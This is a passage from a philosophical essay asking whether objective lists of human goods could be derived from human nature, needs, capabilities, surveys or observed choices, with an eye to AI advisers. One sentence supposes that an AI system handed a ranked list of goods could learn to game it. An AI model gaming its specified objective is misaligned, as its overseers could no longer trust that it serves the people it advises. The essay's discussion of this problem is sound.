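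Scholars disagree about how serious a problem this is. David Bostock seems to count it as the most serious flaw in the *Ethics*, while others are not bothered by it at all. If Aristotle thought it obvious that acting virtuously is in a person's interests, he would have seen no gap between being a good human being and having a good life. But an immoralist thinks a successful cheat does better for himself than an honest man, and nothing in the five steps shows that he is wrong.

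Even a sound version of Aristotle's argument from human nature would leave most of the list unspecified. *Good, Reason and Objectivity in Aristotle* points out that he offers his conclusion only as an outline, with the details to be filled in later. The night nurse could exercise her reason well in a choir or in an art history class, so the conclusion doesn't settle which would be better for her.

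### Perfectionism

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) is the best-known modern attempt to base the list on human nature. Von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success* (2024), divides perfectionism into three parts. The first is the principle that developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature is good for a human being. The second is an account of which capacities are central, and the third is an account of what developing and exercising them involves. Only the principle is supposed to be evaluative. If that is right, someone could give a machine the principle and leave it to derive the list by studying people.

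Hurka argues that knowledge belongs on the list because it develops a central human capacity. He counts a capacity as central if it is essential to human beings, meaning that nothing could lack it and still be human. Theoretical rationality, the capacity to form beliefs on the basis of evidence, passes this test. Exercising it to a high degree means having many true and justified beliefs that connect in complex ways, which amounts to knowing a lot. The philosopher Gwen Bradford makes a parallel case for achievement. She starts from capacities that are characteristic of humans, including practical rationality, which people use to make good plans, and the will, which they use to carry them out with great effort.

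Basing the list on human nature would answer the charge that objective lists are arbitrary. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, presents perfectionism as an objective list theory with a criterion for inclusion, and Bradford (2017), in *Problems for Perfectionism*, considers this unity its great advantage over a bare list. Hurka would object to classing his view as a theory of well-being, because he rejects the notion of "good for". Glassen's objection therefore doesn't apply to him, but an adviser wants to know what is good for a person.

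One well-known problem is that some human traits, such as digestion and the capacity to suffer hypothermia, seem worthless to exercise. Bradford replies that the capacity to suffer hypothermia would almost certainly not count as central, largely because it leads to death and so conflicts with the other capacities, "seeing as this is a conception of what makes for a good life". Digestion, she says, obviously matters, but only for what it makes possible. Both verdicts are sensible, but they seem to rely on a prior idea of a good life, and a perfectionist who wants to derive the good life from human nature can't use that idea to pick out the traits. George Sher, another perfectionist, warned of this circularity. If an activity is valuable because it exercises a fundamental capacity, its value can't be what makes the capacity fundamental.

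Dale Dorsey takes the objection further. He doubts that any account of human nature, however convincing, would change our minds about well-being. If biologists proved that digestion is more central to human nature than reasoning, hardly anyone would rank digestion above friendship as a part of well-being.

Pleasure raises the opposite problem, because it seems good for people whether or not it develops their capacities. Daniel Haybron imagines Angela, a diplomat who could retire to a life of creature comforts. Many people think she would do at least as well in retirement, though she would exercise fewer of her talents. Aristotle's observation that excellent activity is itself pleasant doesn't solve the problem, because her comforts are passive. Antti Kauppinen suggests counting past exercise too, so that a life goes better when each capacity is exercised at some point. Angela would exercise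 her social and emotional capacities in retirement. Bradford worries that, on this view, a life would presumably also go better for exercising the capacities for pain and sadness.

Perfectionists could add the capacity for pleasure to the central human capacities, but this would not explain why pain is bad. Someone with toothache is also exercising a capacity well, namely her capacity to feel pain. Fletcher's *A Painful End for Perfectionism?* (2022) argues that even Bradford's most sophisticated version of the theory leaves the badness of some pains unexplained. Hurka later gave up on a single explanation and treated pleasure as a separate good. That position is reasonable, but it is an objective list with an explanation for only some of its items.

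Von Kriegstein argues that perfectionists can't explain the value of knowledge and achievement, the goods their theory is supposed to explain best. Two detectives can both exercise their rationality to the full, but if someone plants false evidence in front of one of them, only the other will know who committed the crime. Similarly, the Wright brothers could have planned as carefully and worked as hard without ever flying. The theory supports the value of careful reasoning and effort, whether or not they succeed. A perfectionist can accept this, but most people think success is a large part of what makes an achievement worth having.

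Each of these problems can be fixed, but von Kriegstein objects to the way the fixes are made. A philosopher who adjusts her account of human nature until it yields the list she already believed in can't then cite the list as evidence for the account, just as an engineer who tuned a system on the exam questions couldn't cite its exam results as evidence of its ability. Perfectionists would need an independent argument for their principle. Bradford concedes that there is a "deep problem" about why developing human nature should be good at all, and replies that every theory of well-being faces a similar puzzle. She is probably right, but the machine's one sentence about value would still come from reflective judgement, and so would the decisions to exclude hypothermia and include pleasure.

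### Needs and harm

A more modest approach is to ask what goes wrong when people lack something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes needs as a possible bridge between "is" and "ought". In its example, John has a migraine and needs a painkiller. His need seems to be a plain fact, and it also seems to give anyone who has a painkiller a reason to hand it over. But some needs give nobody a reason to meet them, such as an arsonist's need for a match.

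David Wiggins separated instrumental needs, which depend on some further aim, from categorical needs, which a person must meet to avoid harm. He thought the needs that matter morally are those that would cause serious harm if unmet, are hard to change, and can be met by hardly anything else. Food meets these conditions, but a place in one particular choir does not.

Len Doyal and Ian Gough (1991) made this approach much easier to measure. In *Physical Health and Autonomy*, they define serious harm as "the fundamental and sustained impairment of social participation". To avoid it in any society, people need good physical health and autonomy, meaning the mental ability to weigh options and make decisions. Both depend on intermediate needs, including clean water, protective housing, safe work, security in childhood, close relationships, economic security and education. For each of these, they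 propose indicators that researchers can collect. A machine could do much of this work, since finding out which children grow up unable to take part in the life around them, and why, is ordinary social science.

This produces mostly a list of causes. Close relationships are on it because they protect health and autonomy, so the list doesn't tell us whether friendship is good in itself. Art is not on it. An assistant that followed Doyal and Gough would take the nurse's loneliness and lost sleep seriously, but would have little basis for choosing between a choir and a weekly card game. Needs theorists distinguish a need from its satisfiers. Everyone may need recreation, but one person gets it from music and another from mountain walks. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, observes that relativists rarely object to needs as abstract as avoiding serious harm. They object when someone says exactly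 what would meet those needs, which is what policymakers and advisers have to know.

"Harm" may also already assume a view of well-being. In *Needing and Necessity*, Fletcher argues that "needs" works like "must". To say that a person needs X is to say that she has X in every possible situation that meets some standard. In "Hillary needs water", the standard is that she avoids harm, so the sentence means that she has water in every possible situation in which she avoids harm. On the simplest version, which Fletcher finds plausible, harm is a fall in well-being from its present level, so she needs X when her well-being would fall without it. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, likewise holds that needing something means that the quality of one's life depends on it in a certain way.

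On this analysis, nobody can work out what people need without knowing what W measures. For example, a hedonist would say that the businessman whose family only pretends to love him doesn't need their love as long as he never finds out, while a list theorist would say that he needs it anyway.

Doyal and Gough avoid the circle by defining serious harm in terms of social participation, which researchers can observe, but this puts the value judgement into the definition. Fletcher describes Felipe, a flourishing man with an illness that won't kill him or destroy his agency, but will leave him with long periods of moderate pain, less enjoyment and less ability to pursue his projects. He seems to need a transplant. If he could still work and bring up his children without one, Doyal and Gough would have trouble calling his condition serious harm. They can reply that they are describing a minimum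 everyone requires, not the whole of a good life. For that purpose the circle hardly matters, because hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists all agree that starvation is bad for people.

Needs may cover more than a minimum. Fardell's *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction* argues that some people's well-being consists largely in satisfying "personal needs", which arise from their own commitments. A lifelong pianist, for example, might need to play the piano, though most people do not. Personal needs are closer to what an adviser wants to know, but they make the list differ from person to person, and studying the human species would not reveal what is on the pianist's list.

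### Whether science can discover flourishing

On AI alignment forums, where people discuss how to make AI systems pursue the right ends, one contributor argues that human preferences are a poor target for AI because they often diverge from human flourishing. On this view, what is good for humans is a fact about human nature that biology, psychology, sociology and history can help to discover. The contributor's examples of such goods are physical and cognitive health, social bonds, meaningful work, self-direction and learning. Several of the claims involved are scientific, but the case of social bonds shows that not all of them are.

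| Claim | Kind | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation makes people ill and unhappy | Empirical | Studies comparing isolated people with others |
| People in nearly all societies form close bonds | Empirical | History and anthropology |
| Close bonds are good for people apart from their effects | Evaluative | Judgements about lives that differ only in this |
| People sometimes want things that leave them worse off | Both | Data on choices, plus a standard for "worse off" |
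| An AI system should be guided by a person's good where it differs from her preferences | Evaluative | Arguments about help and respect |

The first two claims could be true and the third false. A hedonist would accept every study of isolation but say that bonds matter because loneliness hurts. History is also doubtful evidence for the third claim, since people in nearly all societies have fought wars as well as formed bonds.

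A defender could reply that medicine is clearly a science, yet doctors treat a broken leg as bad for the patient without waiting for philosophers to agree. This is a good reply for health and severe deprivation, where almost everyone shares the evaluative premise, so it can go unstated. It is much less convincing for meaningful work. To find out whether meaningful work is better for people than pleasant idleness, a psychologist must first decide which work is meaningful and what would count as better.

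The same contributor wants a system to understand what is good for people and act on that understanding, rather than have engineers give it a ranked list of goods, because people would dispute the ranking and the system could learn to game it. But somebody has to check whether the system has understood, and they need a standard to check it against. An AI that reasoned well about evidence might also come to reason well about value, but it would then be doing philosophy, with the same kinds of evidence that philosophers have.

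### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum puts the value judgement in the open. She begins with the idea of a life worthy of human dignity, in which people can function in what Marx called a "truly human" way, and argues that such a life requires ten capabilities:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: being in good health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
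3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault, with choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using them with the benefit of an education, and having pleasurable experiences.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling gratitude or justified anger, without overwhelming fear.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and planning one's own life.
7. Affiliation: living with others and caring about them, and having the standing of an equal.
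8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property and seeking work on equal terms.

"Truly human" can't be a biological description, because a woman who never learned to read is as human as anyone. Nussbaum's point is that her society has denied her something she was entitled to. Nussbaum (2014) explains that people come to understand why bodily integrity matters by looking at lives blighted by sexual violence, and why education matters partly by thinking, as Adam Smith did, about how people's capabilities are "mutilated and deformed" without it.

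A machine could collect a huge amount of useful evidence of this kind. But people deprived of one thing are usually deprived of others too. The woman who can't read may also earn less, depend on her husband and be unable to follow a doctor's instructions, so her case shows that literacy is important but not whether it matters in itself. Nussbaum doesn't need to settle that, because her list is a political one that people with different religions and philosophies can all endorse.

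Of the theories covered here, Nussbaum's gives a machine the most to work with. It could check a person's real opportunities against each of the ten capabilities on her list. It should not add them up, because in Nussbaum's view a society that neglects one capability to promote the others has failed its citizens. But each nation has to set its own thresholds and fill in the details, so a free speech law that suits Germany might be too restrictive for the United States. The list is also only a minimum, so if the nurse has every opportunity on it, how she spends her two free evenings is up to her.

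### Sen's refusal to fix a list

Amartya Sen, the economist who founded the capability approach, has declined to provide such a list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) warns against building a "mausoleum" for a list meant to serve every purpose and never change. He does not object to lists in general, and he helped to develop the United Nations' Human Development Index, which deliberately covers very little because it was designed to compare countries using available statistics.

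Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives three reasons against fixing a permanent list, which would give any omitted capability a weight of zero in every future exercise. First, people use lists for different purposes, and a measure of poverty needs different items from a charter of rights. Second, conditions change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, but the internet has since made access to communication important to all Indians. Third, people learn from public discussion. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to freedoms that few had recognised, such as freedom from fixed family roles.

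He makes a similar argument about weights. Suppose someone ranks nourishment above shelter, so that the smallest gain in nourishment outweighs any loss of shelter. This ranking is absurd when people are well fed but sleeping in the rain, though food may rightly come first in a famine.

Nussbaum replies that freedom is too vague a goal without a list. Some freedoms are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and some are bad, such as a firm's freedom to pollute. Asking what people would pay for each freedom doesn't show which ones matter, since a motorcyclist might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while some citizens would want to be paid to vote. She also thinks claims of justice can be sound long before the public accepts them, as Martin Luther King's were.

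Sen has a partial answer, because by public reasoning he means open discussion with free access to information, rather than a vote. The discussion must also include people outside the society. A government couldn't justify keeping girls out of school by pointing to a local consensus that it had protected from criticism. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, objects that Sen assumes the value of deliberation without deliberating about it. That seems correct, although assuming this is a much smaller step than assuming the value of ten capabilities.

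The two approaches may produce similar lists in practice. Ingrid Robeyns, who sided with Sen on method, worked with a varied group of collaborators to draw up a list for measuring inequality between men and women. According to an account from Pomona College, it was quite similar to Nussbaum's. This is mildly encouraging, but it does not independently confirm Nussbaum's list, because that list was already well known.

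A machine could apply Nussbaum's list, but Sen's procedure is a discussion among the people concerned, which no outside system can complete for them. An AI could supply facts, bring in arguments from other countries, or point out whose voices were missing. It could even simulate the debate and predict the outcome. But the people concerned might reject the prediction when they saw it, and their arguments might produce an idea that was not in the training data.

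Sen is writing about societies, but one of his examples also applies to advice for one person. Natasha has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, they violate her freedom even though she does what she would have done anyway. An assistant that signed the nurse up for a choir without asking would wrong her in a smaller way, even if it correctly predicted that she would say yes.

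## Surveys of what people want, enjoy and miss

Sen thinks the people concerned should discuss what matters to them. Surveys are an easier way to consult them, and researchers have asked thousands of people what they want from life. In *The Desirability of the Good*, Reichlin (2025) gives objective list theorists a reason to care about the answers.

### Reichlin's five conditions

Reichlin is looking for a principle that decides what goes on the list, in answer to the charge that the list is arbitrary. He starts from a remark by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who pointed out that "desirable" does not mean the same as "desired". Something is desirable if people have reason to want it, even if they don't want it yet. In Reichlin's view a good is desirable, and so belongs on the list, if and only if it meets five conditions:

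1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who have it welcome it, including those who didn't want it beforehand.
3. The satisfaction it brings is lasting.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it, even if they barely noticed it before.

Shy people illustrate the second condition, because many don't look for friends but are glad to have them once someone persuades them to try. The third condition excludes revenge and power over others, which many people want but which rarely satisfy anyone for long. Family ties illustrate the fourth, since a person may realize only in conversation that her brother is part of what makes her life good. Health is the clearest example of the fifth. People rarely enjoy being healthy, but they notice at once when they fall ill.

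Reichlin thinks six goods pass the test: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. He leaves out virtue because too many virtuous people are unhappy. He also doubts that pleasure belongs, since most pleasures are brief. This doubt is surprising because the test relies so heavily on satisfaction. A hedonist would say that many brief pleasures can add up to a good life.

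### Whether this is desire theory in disguise

Reichlin argues that people's desires reveal which things are good but don't make them good, so the view isn't a desire theory, even though three of its five conditions mention wanting, enjoying or missing. In the same way, a full restaurant is evidence that the food is good, but the customers don't improve the cooking. The evidence can also mislead. If people badly want something but are usually disappointed when they get it, Reichlin concludes that it wasn't good for them.

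A critic could say that Reichlin's view is still an informed desire theory. He answers that his test is stricter, because a fully informed person might want something that fails it. The test also relies on the considered judgements of ordinary people, including the emotions they feel among friends, rather than on the judgement of an ideally rational observer.

These replies show that Reichlin's view differs from the usual informed desire theory, but they leave it unclear what makes friendship good. He says that desirability is the property that makes the items on the list good, and that the five conditions are necessary and sufficient for desirability. Together, these claims suggest that friendship is good for people because most people want it, enjoy it and miss it. His theory would then be based on attitudes after all, though on those of most people rather than those of the person concerned.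 It would imply that a contented hermit is missing something good because of how most people feel about friends, which is hard to believe.

Elsewhere Reichlin says that desirability rests on basic features of human nature, such as the fact that humans are social animals. If the five conditions are only evidence of what is good, friendship might still be good for people even if a virus left everyone indifferent to friends and so destroyed the evidence. This reading suits list theorists better, but they must then use human nature to explain why friendship is good, and perfectionists have had great trouble doing that. Reichlin says his theory needs no particular perfectionist view. That is true of it as a way of finding out what is good, but it is incomplete as an explanation of why those things are good.

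### Turning the conditions into measurements

Reichlin supports his conditions mostly by appeal to common experience. Researchers could test all five, with varying difficulty.

| Condition | What researchers could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Most people want it | Choices between descriptions of two lives | Almost anything that sounds pleasant passes |
| Those who get it welcome it | Ratings by people who gained it without seeking it | Most people who gain friends were looking for them |
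| The satisfaction lasts | Repeated surveys of the same people over years | People's standards may change along the way |
| People can come to appreciate it | Answers before and after a conversation about it | Skilled persuasion can also produce agreement |
| People miss it when it is gone | Answers before and after a loss | People also miss things that harm them |

The fourth condition is the hardest to test. Reichlin's wording, that people come to appreciate a good's benefit, assumes that the good has one. A researcher can observe only that people changed their minds. To show that they had discovered a benefit, she would need to know that the conversation was fair and that a similar conversation about something worthless would not have changed their minds.

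### What people choose

The most thorough evidence on the first condition comes from *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), later published in the *American Economic Review*. These economists wanted to help governments measure well-being, and they saw that nobody had a systematic way to choose survey questions or weight the answers. They collected 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology, economics and their own discussions. Of these, 113 concerned a person's own life and 23 concerned society.

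In a December 2011 survey, American internet users saw pairs of options that would affect the next four years of their lives. A typical pair differed in two to six randomly chosen aspects. One option might offer "somewhat higher" health and the other "much higher" social status, with everything else equal. Respondents said which option they preferred and how strongly. The main analysis used 4,608 people and excluded anyone who finished in under eight minutes.

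From about 50,000 of these choices, the researchers estimated a weight for each personal aspect with the equation

P = α + β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + … + β₁₁₃r₁₁₃ + error

Here P is the respondent's preference, from −1 for strongly preferring the first option to +1 for strongly preferring the second. Each r is the difference between the options in one aspect, from −1 when the first has much more of it to +1 when the second does, with 0 meaning they are equal. Each β is the weight of that aspect, and α accounts for a slight tendency to choose whichever option came first. If the first option offers much better health and the second much more beauty, the estimated P is −0.02 − 0.42 + 0.11 = −0.33. The average respondent would therefore prefer better health, but not strongly.

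The table shows the survey items closest to the goods on philosophers' lists, along with two that philosophers usually leave off.

| Good | Closest survey item | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Your health | 0.42 |
| Virtue | Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 |
| Close relationships | The quality of your family relationships | 0.37 |
| Autonomy | Having many options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 |
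| Meaning | Your sense that your life is meaningful and has value | 0.32 |
| Self-respect | Your pride and respect for yourself | 0.29 |
| Happiness | How happy you feel | 0.26 |
| Knowledge | Your knowledge, skills and access to information | 0.22 |
| Achievement | Your sense of achievement and excellence | 0.21 |
| Pleasure | The amount of pleasure in your life | 0.20 |
| Play | The amount of fun and play in your life | 0.12 |
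| Beauty and art | How much beauty you experience | 0.11 |
| Status | Your social status | −0.06 |
| Power | Your power over other people | −0.09 |

"The overall well-being of you and your family" had the largest weight, 0.46. Financial security came sixth, though most accounts treat it as a cause of well-being, not a part of it.

These results fit list theories in that people care about many things besides feeling happy. Most of the goods that philosophers list had clearly positive weights, but so did nearly everything else. Of the 113 personal aspects, only status and power had negative weights, so a survey like this excludes very little, a weakness that Fletcher's tests share. Respondents also could not answer that they were indifferent.

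The weights measure how much people want a little more of something, given what they already have. A low weight for beauty could mean that people doubt its value or that they have enough of it. Philosophers who put art on the list claim that it is good, and a low weight is compatible with that claim.

The negative weights for status and power fit Reichlin's view that power doesn't satisfy people for long, but plenty of other evidence suggests that people do want status. The researchers suspect that respondents reported the preferences they would like to have. If so, a system trained on these answers would learn people's ideals, which may be a better guide to their good than their cravings, but may also reflect less accurately what they actually want.

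### A larger survey

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much larger survey by the same group. The researchers collected over a million choices from 3,358 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents first rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes, such as raising their family's happiness from 58 to 62 or their financial security from 70 to 75. Someone who values each point of family happiness at M₁ and each point of financial security at M₂ should choose the first change if 4M₁ is greater than 5M₂. By varying the sizes of the changes, the researchers could estimate the ratio of M₁ to M₂.

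Family, money and health again ranked highest in the analysis of 126 aspects. Parents valued a one-point gain in their children's health as much as a 67-point gain in an average aspect. People valued satisfaction with their own lives only about twice as much as an average aspect, although many governments and researchers use it as a measure of overall well-being.

To check whether respondents were just trying to look good, the researchers had people rate how embarrassing it would be to admit wanting each aspect. Such concerns explained about 15 per cent of the differences in weight, which suggests that the results don't come mainly from vanity. However, the raters came from the same pool as the people who made the choices.

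The weight on children's health raises a different problem. A mother might gladly give up her own comfort, friendships and career to cure her child. That shows how much she cares about the child, but it doesn't show that she would be better off with the cure than with what she gave up. Benjamin and colleagues study preferences, and they expect the difference between what people prefer and what is good for them to be small in their surveys. That is probably true for sleep or pain, but the difference may be very large for children's health. A system that treated these weights as measures of a parent's own well-being would recommend almost unlimited self-sacrifice.

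### Friendship, health and religion

None of the 113 personal items in the earlier survey was simply having friends. The survey data therefore give less direct support to friendship than one would expect, but they don't show that people care little about it. Having people to turn to in time of need had a weight of 0.28, the happiness of one's friends 0.19, and not being lonely 0.15. The last weight may be low because people who aren't lonely don't think much about loneliness.

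On the second condition, researchers could study people who made friends by accident, for example because a university assigned them to share a room. If those who hadn't wanted company were just as glad of it a year later, that would be better evidence than the testimony of people who went looking for friends. Friendship seems to meet the fifth condition easily, since people grieve when a friend dies. Even strong grief doesn't show that friendship is good apart from its effects, though, because a bereaved person may be missing the comfort and practical help that her friend gave her.

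Health does extremely well on the first condition, with the third largest weight in the 2012 study. Its performance on the fifth condition doesn't show that it is more than a means to other things, though Reichlin thinks it does. Someone who falls ill also loses energy, comfort and plans, so she would miss her health just as much if she valued it only for the sake of these. The woman who never finds out that she has one kidney is a better test, because she has lost some health and nothing else.

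Durable loss is also harder to establish than immediate loss. If people who become disabled miss their former health terribly for a year and then report being about as satisfied as before, the result of Reichlin's test is unclear. They may have replaced what they lost with other goods, lowered their expectations, or come to see that health mattered less than they thought, and researchers can't determine which from a satisfaction score.

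Religion is the most difficult of the three, and Reichlin names it among the items that list theorists dispute. Benjamin and colleagues broke it into 15 aspects that they thought might explain its appeal and that many non-religious people also value, such as being among people who share one's beliefs. That aspect had a fairly high weight of 0.26. A sense of connection with "the universe or the power behind the universe", which is closer to what Finnis means by religion, had a weight of only 0.12.

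Breaking religion up this way made sense for measuring well-being across a country, but it makes the survey a poor test of whether religion itself belongs on the list. A believer might value prayer because she thinks someone hears it, and community and purpose together would not replace that for her. Results for the other conditions depend heavily on whom researchers ask. Converts who find no satisfaction in a church often leave, so those who stay are usually satisfied. Some people who lose their faith miss it for the rest of their lives, and others feel only relief. To apply Reichlin's word "most", someone has to decide whether to count everyone who has ever been religious, everyone who was once devout, or only those who gave it a serious try.

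### How lay people judge a life

Choice surveys record what people want for themselves. Experimental philosophers ask people how well a life goes for the person living it, which is closer to the philosophical question. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues set out to compare hedonism, desire theory and objective lists this way in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*.

Their first experiment had 1,253 participants, each of whom read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. The stories varied one of three things: how happy he was, whether he had wanted that career, or how successful he became. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well his life went for him. Ratings averaged 3.86 when Richard was unhappy and 6.68 when he was happy. Success made less difference, raising the average from 5.42 to 6.71, and having wanted the career raised it from 5.59 to 6.55.

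In the second experiment, with 1,128 participants, happiness conflicted with either getting what one wanted or being successful. In one story, Jenny loves teaching ballet in a small town, though she always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In the opposite story, she is a famous ballerina in Paris, just as she wanted, but she is miserable. Happy characters who hadn't got what they wanted averaged 5.57, while unhappy characters who had got it averaged 3.71. When happiness conflicted with success, the happy characters averaged 5.02 and the successful ones 3.89.

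Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that lay people are pluralists who count happiness, success and satisfied desires, but give happiness the most weight. They admit that the happy characters may have been happier than the successful ones were successful, which would exaggerate the role of happiness. To check, they asked participants how happy, successful and satisfied each character seemed. In the stories that set happiness against desire, perceived happiness predicted the final rating far better than whether the character had got what she wanted (standardised weights of 0.66 and 0.09).

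The details of the stories weaken this conclusion. Jenny the teacher spends her weekends bowling with friends, while Jenny the ballerina goes to parties where she feels she has to impress celebrities. Some participants may have rated the teacher's life highly because she had real friends. In the first experiment, the unhappy Richard also feels that he never lived up to his promise, so he has an unsatisfied desire as well as a low mood. Fame is also a poor example of an objective-list good, since few philosophers include it. An experiment that compared happiness with knowledge or love might have turned out differently.

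Bronsteen and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron that did involve love. Participants read about a cheerful man who doesn't know that his family and friends despise him, a case very like Kagan's deceived businessman. His feelings affected their ratings most, but the deception mattered too. It had a larger effect when participants rated whether he had a good life or was "doing well" than when they rated whether he was happy. In further experiments, good circumstances had a sizeable effect on judgements of well-being, though feelings had a larger one.

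Professional philosophers lean the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 53 per cent accepted an objective list theory, 19 per cent a desire theory and 13 per cent hedonism. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a philosopher who accepts an objective list can include pleasure and give it more weight than anything else on the list.

Lay people's judgements about Richard and Jenny also seem to conflict with the choice surveys, where feeling happy ranked well below family and health. This is partly because the experiments never offered health or family as the alternative. People may also think about everything they care about when they choose for themselves, but only about how well the life went for the person living it when they judge a stranger's. If so, engineers who wanted labels for well-being would do better to ask people to judge strangers' lives, even though questions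 about people's own choices have produced far more data.

### From shared belief to goodness

Even perfect surveys would show only what people believe or want. Suppose the true value of some good is v and each person's judgement of it is v + b + e, where b is an error everyone shares and e is that person's own error. With enough respondents, the individual errors cancel out and the average approaches v + b, but adding respondents does not reduce b. Crisp's evolutionary argument about accomplishment concerns shared errors like b.

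Surveys still have some value. Bronsteen and colleagues point out that philosophers have to start from what people believe, and that a theory of the good which nobody cares about would give nobody a reason to act. If most people reject a philosopher's list, she should want an explanation of where they went wrong. *How to Study Well-Being* recommends that researchers go back and forth between philosophical argument and data, revising their concepts accordingly. That seems right, but the stated aim is to develop concepts that suit particular purposes. A hospital could end up with an excellent measure for its patients without anyone having shown that the items on it are good in themselves.

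A more specific worry is that people adapt to deprivation. *Determinants of Well-Being* mentions economists' attempts to deal with preferences that adapt to circumstances. In a village where girls have never gone to school, the women might tell an interviewer that they don't want an education, and they can't miss one they never had. Education would then fail the first condition, and there would be no way to test the fifth.

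Reichlin has a good reply, because his second condition concerns people who get the good. If women who learn to read are glad of it, including those who went to class reluctantly, their answers count against the earlier indifference. But people also adapt to what they are given. A woman pushed into an early marriage may come to say it was for the best, perhaps because she is making the most of a life she can't change.

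Surveys could test whether people simply adapt to whatever they have by comparing those who gain something with those who lose it. If they do, people who learn to read should come to like reading, and people who lose the ability should eventually stop minding. If the first group stays glad and the second keeps missing it, adaptation alone can't explain both. Researchers would still need to rule out other explanations, such as the effect of reading on income, but this result would be much stronger evidence than a single survey of either group.

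Deprivation doesn't always reduce desire, either. Benjamin and colleagues found in their 2025 survey that respondents with low levels of an aspect of well-being tended to put more weight on it, especially when people lack it because it is hard to get. Older respondents, for example, put more weight on physical health. Unlike the village women, though, people who remember being healthy know what they are missing.

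The choice of respondents also affects the results. Both choice surveys covered only Americans, and the 2012 sample was whiter, better educated and more often married than the country as a whole. In that sample, men and women, rich and poor, and liberals and conservatives gave broadly similar weights to aspects of their own lives, which lends some support to Gabriel's claim that people disagree fairly little about well-being. These groups disagreed more about policies for the whole nation. Liberals gave the condition of animals and nature more weight than any other aspect that could affect a person's own life or society, while conservatives ranked it far down the list.

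Finally, people can't choose options that researchers leave off the questionnaire, as the missing question about friendship shows. The 2012 researchers used only English-language sources, which they note rarely mention ugly goals such as racist ones. The later survey drew on a pool of more than 2,000 aspects, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because researchers still decide when two items mean the same thing.

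### Whether the agreement will last

In surveys, people agree most on family, health and security. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) discusses whether people will come to share the right values in a future with very advanced AI. It gives several reasons to doubt that present agreement is deep.

Food, health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. But once everyone is healthy and rich, and technology can shape lives very precisely, hedonists and desire theorists will want different things. A hedonist may aim for undifferentiated bliss, which a desire theorist would consider almost worthless because a person in that state has hardly any desires left to satisfy.

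People also have reasons to conform. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the shared view is true, because people's judgements are not independent.

The third reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same spot are bound to be close together after walking ten metres, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. This comparison assumes that reflection is at least partly a random walk. If good arguments tend to lead people to the same conclusions, as they do in mathematics, more reflection could bring them closer together. Nobody knows which is more likely for questions about well-being, though the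 long disagreement between hedonists and their critics is some evidence against convergence.

The table of survey weights fits Forethought's first reason quite well. Health ranks near the top, and every theory of well-being can explain why people want it. Beauty, pleasure and knowledge, on which the theories differ, rank much lower. Family relationships are an important exception, since many people seem to value them for their own sake.

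Reichlin expects the list to grow as circumstances change and people discover new goods that meet his conditions. But if people's attitudes diverged as much as Forethought thinks they might, one group could want, enjoy and miss friendship while another did none of these. Someone who takes the five conditions as evidence would then have to say either that one group was mistaken or that the groups' natures had diverged so much that different things were good for them. A survey of their attitudes wouldn't show which explanation was right.

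## Inferring goods from people's choices

Surveys depend on what people are willing and able to tell researchers, so economists have often preferred to study people's choices. If someone takes tea when she could have had coffee at the same price, economists conclude that she prefers tea and call this a revealed preference. Phones and websites record billions of choices, which gives a machine far more evidence than any survey could collect.

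To learn about flourishing from people's choices, a machine would have to infer what people want from what they do, and then infer what is good for them from what they want. An objective-list theorist needs the second step, while a desire theorist barely needs it. Most of the mathematical work is on the first step, which is hard even with unlimited data.

### Working back from behaviour to rewards

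Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that maximises it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), that of inferring from someone's behaviour the reward function she is maximising. A system can try a reward function, work out how a person maximising it would behave, compare that with what she actually did, and adjust the function until the two match.

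This can work very well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how engineers applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips. The system estimated how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Most travellers know where they are going and want to get there, so the routes they choose are good evidence of what they want from a route.

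People also make mistakes, and engineers usually treat these as random noise. On the most common model, the probability that someone chooses option c is proportional to e^(bU(c)), where U(c) is the value she expects from c and b measures how reliably she picks the better option. At b = 0 she chooses at random, and as b grows she almost always picks the best. If the night nurse goes to choir three times as often as she stays in to watch television, the model implies

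U(choir) − U(television) = (ln 3)/b ≈ 1.1/b

and the system concludes that choir is worth more to her. That is reasonable if her slips are random. But if the same temptation catches her every evening, the system will mistake the temptation for value. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications.

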